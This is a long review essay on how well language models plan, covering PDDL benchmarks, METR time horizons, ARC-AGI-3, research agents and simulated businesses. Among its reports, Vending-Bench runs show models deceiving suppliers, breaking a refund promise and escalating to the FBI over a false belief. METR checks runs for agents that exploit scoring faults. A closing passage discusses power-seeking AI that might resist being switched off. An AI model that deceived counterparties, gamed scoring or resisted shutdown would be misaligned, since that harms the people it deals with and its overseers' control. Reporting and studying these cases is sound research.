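*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of language models with classical planners. Its authors first posted it in November 2025 and added newer models in 2026. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and the longest plan for them from LAMA, a classical planner, has 1,194 steps.

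Each model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools, so it could not run a planner or write its own. A standard checking program tested every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The strongest of them, Scorpion Maidu, had won the 2023 competition's main category for planners that may return any valid plan.

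The researchers also made an obfuscated copy of each problem by replacing all the names with random strings, which does not affect a classical planner. The table shows how many of the 45 problems in each domain were solved.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
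| Floortile (painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

LAMA solved 204 problems, one fewer than GPT-5. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, solved none, and GPT-4.1 solved 20. OpenAI's models went from failing every problem to matching a strong classical planner in about three years. Most of that improvement came with the move to reasoning models.

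Gemini's small lead over the best planner depends on the choice of domains. Without Spanner and Childsnack, Scorpion Maidu leads Gemini by 181 to 156. In Spanner, a worker walks one way along a path towards some loose nuts, and each spanner on the path can tighten only one nut. The obvious solution is to pick up every spanner on the way. Estimates that ignore delete lists are misleading here because they treat a used spanner as still usable. This helps to explain why LAMA solved only 15 Spanner tasks.

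The language models did worst in Rovers, where several vehicles must share the work of collecting samples, taking pictures and sending data. Gemini solved 16 of these problems and LAMA solved 34. Sokoban was also difficult, perhaps because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Miconic is easier to understand, since a lift can fetch and deliver each passenger, and all three classical planners solved every problem. Gemini failed nine, possibly because of mistakes in very long plans, though GPT-5 produced one valid plan there of 1,729 steps.

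Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often followed a standard method. In Blocksworld, it tended to put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. This is a sensible approach, and the model still had to apply it to a new arrangement and keep track of where every block was. But the standard domains allow many shortcuts of this sort, so good results on them are weak evidence that language models can solve hard problems in general, just as they were for classical planners.

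Language models need far more computing power than classical planners. A classical planner runs on one processor core and typically solves its problems in seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory to run, and Gemini sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single obfuscated problem. Corrêa and colleagues also stress that language models offer no guarantee. Their plans may be invalid, so something else has to check them, and a model's failure to find a plan doesn't show that none exists.

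### Short plans and long plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, asked whether Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest one. They used Blocksworld problems in which the blocks needed for a new tower were in different piles, which makes the minimum easy to calculate. Each unwanted block costs two actions to remove, and each wanted block after the first costs two to put in place. Three wanted blocks with two, none and three blocks on top of them therefore need

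2 × (2 + 0 + 3) + 2 × (3 − 1) = 14 actions

Gemini found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 wanted blocks, while LAMA had difficulty at about 25. Gemini also found shortest plans when the researchers rewrote the problems as abstract graphs, with no mention of blocks or tables, though it started to fail at smaller sizes.

Bohnet and colleagues report that in the series with increasing numbers of wanted blocks, Gemini solved about 58% of the problems and found the shortest plan for only 21%. These results are less impressive than their description of the model as tracking the optimum almost perfectly. When they put two wanted blocks in each pile, so that clearing one could interfere with the other, Gemini still solved about 58% but found the shortest plan for only 10%. It seems to have had a very good method for problems whose parts were independent and a less efficient one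 for the rest.

### How much the names matter

If language models only retrieved plans by their wording, obfuscation should still make their performance collapse. In Corrêa and colleagues' experiment, the losses varied greatly between models.

| Model | Standard problems solved | Obfuscated problems solved | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
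| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

In its reasoning on the obfuscated problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of the rules, but it never identified the other four domains. Recognising a domain does not seem to have helped much. Gemini solved seven fewer obfuscated problems than standard ones both in the domains it recognised (97 instead of 104) and in those it did not (134 instead of 141).

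Even if the model now retrieves recipes by the structure of a problem instead of its words, as a defender of the retrieval argument could argue, it still has to apply the recipe correctly to unfamiliar objects, sometimes for hundreds of steps. That is much of what the argument's proponents originally said it could not do.

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) report a result that seems to show the opposite. They gave a model 40 small Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the names with meaningless tokens. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 47.5% with half replaced and 40.0% with all replaced. The model never declined to answer, but it produced more malformed or impossible actions when names were replaced.

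The model was Qwen 2.5-72B, a non-reasoning model from 2024, and its output was limited to 2,048 tokens. It lost 41% of its successes, the same proportion that DeepSeek-R1 lost on much harder problems. The model's age and the limit on its output probably explain most of the apparent conflict. Debnath and colleagues showed that names can matter even when the underlying problem is unchanged, but their result is only weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

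### Following steps and seeing what is possible

The other study that seems to conflict with Corrêa and colleagues' findings is harder to dismiss. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,040 questions about planning problems instead of asking only for complete plans. Some questions were about single steps, such as which actions are possible now or what would be true after a certain action. Others were about the whole problem, such as whether a fact could ever become true or which facts must be true at some point in every plan (LAMA's designers called these landmarks).

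The researchers then used a statistical method from educational testing to ask whether one ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two abilities fitted better. In their model, the probability of a correct answer is

σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ₁ is the ability to follow individual steps, θ₂ is the ability to work out what can be reached, and b₁ and b₂ measure how much of each a question requires. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. If θ₁ − b₁ is 3 and θ₂ − b₂ is −1, the probability is 0.95 × 0.27, or about 26%. Raising θ₁ by two points increases it to only about 27%.

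Larger models and longer reasoning clearly made models better at following steps, but hardly changed how well they could work out what can be reached. The hardest kind of question asked about actions that could never become possible. Models got about 3% of these right when they had to produce the answer themselves, and about 63% when they only had to say yes or no, where guessing would get about half right.

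A further experiment located the difficulty more precisely. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the larger models, answered 56.9% of the questions about reachable facts correctly. When the researchers gave it a complete list of what could be reached, its score rose to 70.0%. When they asked it to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly or searched it badly. The model always answered correctly when its program was correct.

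Huang and colleagues tested small models: Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 with up to 27 billion parameters, Gemma 4 with up to 12 billion and Granite 3.3 with up to 8 billion. They acknowledged that larger proprietary models might behave differently, and a flat line up to 27 billion parameters is weak evidence about models many times larger. Still, the models they tested were recent and reasoned before answering, so this result is less likely than Debnath and colleagues' to be due only to outdated technology.

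It also does not directly contradict the competition results. A model can produce a valid plan by following a good procedure without a full account of what is possible. It needs that fuller account to detect that a push in Sokoban has made the puzzle unsolvable, or that a problem had no solution from the start. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested whether two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 could identify unsolvable problems. The models did so in only 32 of 360 attempts, though they wrongly labelled a solvable problem impossible just once in 1,440. These models are old and do not reason at length, so it remains uncertain how well the best models can identify impossible problems.

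### Evidence from inside the models

Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that language models lack a world model, meaning a way to predict the result of an action. Researchers can look for one by training a simple program to read a model's internal values. Huang and colleagues trained such a program to judge whether candidate answers to their questions were valid. It was right 66% of the time, while the model's own stated judgements were right only 50% of the time. The model evidently contained some information about validity that its stated judgements did not reflect.

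*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports a similar gap in models trained specifically on valid plans. Sometimes possible actions could be told apart from impossible ones using the models' internal values, but not using the probabilities the models gave those actions. Models learned more of a domain's rules when they were trained on random walks through it, which cover more of its situations than good plans do. So a language model can learn at least part of a world model, though it may not use it reliably.

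Anthropic researchers found a different kind of looking ahead in March 2025, when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, internal patterns that represent "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line it then wrote ended with "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to choose one word after another and find a rhyme only at the end of the line.

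The researchers changed these patterns to test whether they affected what the model wrote. When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended with "green" and no longer rhymed. The model was choosing the last word first and then writing a line that led to it, much as the General Problem Solver worked back from a goal.

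This is good evidence that a system trained to predict the next word can plan beyond that word. But the plan covered a single line, and carrying it out required only words that fitted together. The model didn't have to predict how an action would change anything outside the text, or recover when something went wrong. This kind of planning is closer to the look-ahead inside Leela's chess network than to solving a problem with hundreds of blocks.

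### Newer models and planners they write

The newest model Corrêa and colleagues tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro. The revised version of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* by La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) includes one later model, GPT-5.4. It compares models that write plans directly with a system in which the same model translates an English description into PDDL and a classical planner finds the plan. The table gives success rates on PlanBench problems.

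| Problems | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with a planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Obfuscated logistics | 7.3% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash nearly solved the test that had defeated GPT-4, and the planner made no real difference. GPT-5.4 scored surprisingly low for a model newer than GPT-5, possibly in part because of how the answers were marked. Another language model compared each answer with a reference solution and could have rejected valid plans that differed from it. GPT-5.4 also got only 5.3% on a set of trip-planning questions where Gemini 3 Flash got 98.4%, a difference too large to attribute confidently to planning ability.

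In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model in these experiments, write heuristics rather than plans. A heuristic guides a planner's search by estimating how far a state is from the goal. They wanted the shortest plans, which a standard search method called A* guarantees if the estimate is never too high. The model therefore also had to prove that its estimate was never too high for any problem in the domain that met some stated conditions, and a proof-checking program called Lean verified the proof. The model could revise its work after seeing errors from Lean and results from the planner.

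For the lift problems in Miconic, the heuristic was

2W + R + F

where W is the number of passengers still waiting, R the number already in the lift, and F the number of other floors the lift has to visit. With three people waiting, one in the lift and five floors to visit, the estimate is 2 × 3 + 1 + 5 = 12. Every waiting passenger has to get in and out, a passenger in the lift has to get out, and each move reaches at most one of the floors, so no plan can be shorter.

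GPT-5.6 produced a heuristic and a valid proof for each of the 13 domains in the study. Using these heuristics, the planner solved 281 of 900 competition problems, compared with 221 for Scorpion, the best existing planner that guarantees shortest plans. It also solved 67 of 270 problems in three domains that the researchers had invented and not yet published, compared with Scorpion's 51.

The proofs are relevant to the weakness that Huang and colleagues found because each one is about what every possible plan must contain. For Spanner, the model's heuristic also detects when too few usable spanners remain to finish the job. GPT-5.6 had a proof checker and repeated attempts, so its results are not directly comparable with those of a small model answering questions alone. But the proofs make it unlikely that language models in general are unable to reason about what can be reached.

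In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue that planning research as a whole is moving towards models that write planners. This approach avoids much of the cost that counted against language models in the earlier comparisons, because the model writes the planner once for each domain and that ordinary program then handles every new problem. The checker also has a larger role than Kambhampati's group had proposed, since Pereira and colleagues used it to verify a method for a whole domain instead of one plan at a time.

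## 2025 to 2026: planning when rules, goals or steps are not supplied

GPT-5.6 could prove facts about every possible plan for a lift because a PDDL file listed everything that could happen to it. Most work has no such file. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to find out why a website has become slow. (An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps and sees the results.) The agent has to learn how this website works, decide what would count as a repair, and choose each step based partly on what the previous one revealed.

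A model with a complete formal description can in principle check its whole plan before acting, but an agent without one discovers some of its mistakes only by making them. A false belief about how the world works also does more damage than a slip in a single step. A traveller from Trento who has misread the date of a flight to Australia will book the train, hotel and bus for the wrong dates, however careful each booking is.

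### How errors accumulate

Errors compound over any long task, as they do in a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right, with independent errors, has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake and about 1 chance in 23,000 of completing 1,000. By this reasoning, even a very reliable system would almost always fail at a long enough task.

People make errors in far more than one step in a thousand and still finish long projects, because they notice most of their errors and repair them. If an agent makes an error with probability p at each step and repairs a share r of its errors, its chance of getting through n steps with no unrepaired error is

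(1 − p × (1 − r))^n

The table shows the results for an agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong.

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine out of ten of its errors can work for ten times as many steps with the same chance of success, just as if it made a tenth as many errors. But the formula overstates how much repairs help. An agent can't undo a sent email or a non-refundable booking, and if it has misunderstood its task, it will probably misjudge its results in the same way.

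Most of the evidence about how well agents plan over long periods comes from software, where mistakes are relatively easy to correct. A program that fails usually produces an error message, and the programmer can restore an earlier version and try again.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Counting steps is a poor way to compare tasks because work such as debugging has no clear division into steps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures how long a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success.

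The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as fast as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours (√(1 × 4) = 2). For some tasks, METR has no reliable human times and uses experts' estimates.

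Each agent attempts every task six times. METR looks for runs in which the agent obtained the score without doing the work, such as by exploiting a fault in the scoring program, and people review the suspicious ones. Finally it fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the length of the task for a person, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

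In August 2025 METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures give a k of about 0.81 and determine the rest of the curve.

| Length of task for a skilled person | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
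| 40 hours | 9% |

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because success declines slowly as tasks get longer. Halving the length of a task from the 50% point raises the chance of success only to about 64%, and reaching 80% requires tasks less than a fifth as long. The 2025 paper found a similar ratio of about five for models in general. Taken literally, GPT-5's curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them properly would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

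Accumulating slips do not fully explain this pattern. If an agent failed only through independent slips at a steady rate, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but GPT-5's was shorter than that. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a likely reason. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures therefore came from something specific it could not do, so trying again would not have helped.

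As METR (2026) pointed out in January, the time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

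### Running out of long tasks

By the end of 2025 the best models were completing most of METR's tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. *Time Horizon 1.1* includes 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. People had been timed on only five of these, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

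| Model | Earlier estimate, minutes | Revised estimate, minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Although GPT-5 itself had not changed, METR's estimate of its time horizon rose by 55%, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

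Estimates for the next models were even less certain. In March METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to about a quarter, and said that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A model that completes nearly every test task provides little evidence of where its success would start to decline. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

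METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is far longer than the 16-hour limit of the older collection, so the figure depends heavily on the new tasks and on estimates of how long they would take people.

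Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

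Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not represent equal progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

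### How far software represents planning

METR's tasks test planning without a full description of the task. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems, so the agent can't list the steps beforehand. But the instructions state the goal clearly, and a program can score the result. The agent never has to work out what its employer wants or persuade a colleague to help.

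These are also the conditions that made chess and protein structure suitable for machine learning. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check whether each answer works. Software horizons should therefore be longer than horizons for planning in general, and they are. In METR's follow-up work, horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models misread the screen. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

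The November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers assessed the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. But they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", so a design could presumably meet the bar without being useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The improvement in test design suggests that models' judgement is improving too, but nobody can reliably measure how fast.

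### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* is a collection of small games that come without instructions or a stated goal. Each game opens with an easy level that introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The score depends on the number of actions, and thinking is free. For each level, the designers took the number of actions h that a typical successful person needed on first seeing the game. If an agent completes the level in a actions, and is no faster than that person, its score for the level is

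(h / a)²

An agent that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 therefore gets 25%. At 50 actions it would get 4%, and the test stops it there. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, they contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the score. An agent that completes the first three levels with twice as many actions as a person, and then gets stuck, scores

(1 + 2 + 3) / 15 × 25% = 10%

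Squaring the ratio penalises players who try everything. A program could eventually complete many games by pressing keys until something happened, but this would be little evidence that it understood them.

*ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores of the leading models at its launch in March 2026: 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20. Completing only the first level of every five-level game at human speed would have earned nearly 7%, so these models made almost no progress. They could see the grid and enter moves well enough, and Opus 4.6 could follow a suitable strategy but not find one for itself. When researchers gave it a set of tools and strategies they had developed on three of the public games, its score on a different game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but on another it stayed at 0%.

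Six months later, those scores were out of date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. In the other, called the Provider Adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and a compression feature shortens long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | With preserved reasoning |
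|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100% at every effort setting when its earlier reasoning was available, and no amount of extra reasoning made up for losing it. ARC Prize keeps the standard set-up because it is the same for every company's models, and believes that a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a person playing the game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both.

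With preserved reasoning and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. It found that once a model had worked out the rules, the model usually carried out its plan about as efficiently as a person would.

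GPT-6 Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which changes it intended to make in what order. In a separate test, where it could also run code, it wrote small planning programs. For a maze with guards, it began with a route-finder, added rules for combat, and then added a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared predictions with what happened in the game. In effect, the model was writing its own version of the PDDL description that people write for a classical planner, and correcting it as it went.

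This is strong evidence that a general model can learn a model of an unfamiliar world and plan with it, but the worlds are small and simple. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, nothing changes while the player thinks, and every game has a definite end. OpenAI may also have trained its models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes signs that models had been trained on tasks like those in the two earlier tests in the series. For example, a version of Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code without having been told it. The games used for scoring are private and differ from the public ones, which reduces this problem but does not rule it out.

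The best run was also expensive, at about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Evidence from real work is less favourable. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

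OpenAI published more detailed figures on 18 November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). It estimated how often its agents completed tasks from researchers without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the following success rates.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
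| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kinds of task changed over the same months, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79% of the tasks of monitoring a training run but failed in 75% of those that involved writing complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Monitoring a run mostly requires recognising known signs of trouble, whereas writing inference code requires predicting how a change will affect a large system.

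These figures can be roughly converted to METR's scale. If the typical length is about 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer one, a logistic curve through the two October figures gives 50% success at a little over two hours and 80% at about a quarter of an hour. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's own tasks was about a working week, nearly twenty times the two-hour figure.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison using data from OpenAI and Google. Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks and 9 minutes for Google's, compared with 26.7 hours for September's best model on a scale derived from METR's. Naam concludes that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

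The gap is too large to dismiss, but weak planning does not explain all of it. The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from a different index of ability, and some of the tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible or badly described. METR removes such tasks from its collection when it finds them. Impossible tasks lower the success rate at every length, which especially shortens the 80% horizon. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon of more than a few seconds. Still, coping with a bad description is part of planning in real work. A good assistant would ask what the researcher meant, or explain early that the task could not be done.

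In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas that the study sampled, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

Results at another employer were consistent with this. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried six models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

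### Running a simulated business

Simulated businesses test whether an agent can keep pursuing a goal for months. In February 2025, Andon Labs released Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and refill the machine. Each job is easy, so the benchmark mainly tests whether the model can do them consistently.

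Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods over five runs. A person ended their single run with $844. But Sonnet's worst run finished with less money than it started with, and every model had some failed runs. In one run, Sonnet assumed an order had arrived when it had not. It could not restock the machine, decided the business had failed and tried to close it. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, Sonnet treated this as a financial crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

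All this started with one wrong assumption, which the model could have corrected by checking the delivery. Instead, it interpreted each new event to fit its mistake. Calculations that treat errors as independent don't cover this case, because the first error made later ones almost certain. Andon Labs found no clear connection between such breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

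Later models were much steadier. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in a new version of the test that covers a full year. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000, so the model stayed in business but fell far short of that. It also failed in different ways from earlier models. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it misled suppliers to get lower prices. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it pursued that aim further than most real business owners would want.

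### Plans for the physical world

To plan in the physical world, a system first has to work out what is in front of it. *Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to PlanBench, the older collection of PDDL problems, tested this without requiring any movement. Its 699 questions are about pictures of rooms, objects and people at work, and 230 of them involve plans with several steps. A model might have to give the order in which to rearrange objects, or find a route.

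| Model | Understanding the space | Following events over time | Planning several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 66.4% | 78.1% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.5% | 78.6% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 69.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.5% | 49.1% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 57.1% | 43.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved slightly more PDDL problems than the best classical planner, including some with hundreds of objects. When it had to work out the scene from pictures, it answered fewer than half of the planning questions correctly. These questions are too different from PDDL problems for a strict comparison, but its low score for spatial understanding suggests that it often planned from a mistaken idea of the scene. Even good models did surprisingly badly on some tasks. Kimi K3 solved only 10% of the rearrangement problems, and Qwen3.8-Max got only 38% when it had to keep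 count of objects across a series of images. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

Moving a body adds more sources of error, and most household jobs consist of several physical tasks in a row. A robot with a 60% chance of success at each task and no way to recover from a failure would complete three in a row only about 22% of the time.

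## Forecasts that rested on the gap, and how they turned out

A forecast that machines will soon translate as well as professionals covers one task. The most debated forecasts concern jobs, scientific research and the possible loss of control of AI, which all depend on planning. A translator also has to agree on deadlines and ask clients what they meant, and a biologist with a perfect structure predictor still has to decide which protein is worth studying.

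The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made this dependence explicit for loss of control. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first circulated in 2021, concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They are capable of agentic planning, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) summarises as making and executing plans "in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world". They also have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, meaning that they can work out about as well as a person what would happen if they had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning them off.

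AlphaFold does not plan. Stockfish plans, but its world model contains only a chessboard, so it has no strategic awareness. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that systems with all the required properties would be possible and affordable to build by 2070. Multiplying this by the probabilities of five further steps gave about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by then, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. A better translation program would hardly affect the calculation unless progress on narrow tasks also brings planning closer, which forecasters have disagreed about for decades.

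### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), credits Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying the "first-step fallacy", the belief that early success shows one is on the way to the goal. Dreyfus believed that the unexpected obstacle to further progress was always common sense. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Mitchell found the same assumption in publicity that described Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3 as steps towards much more general AI.

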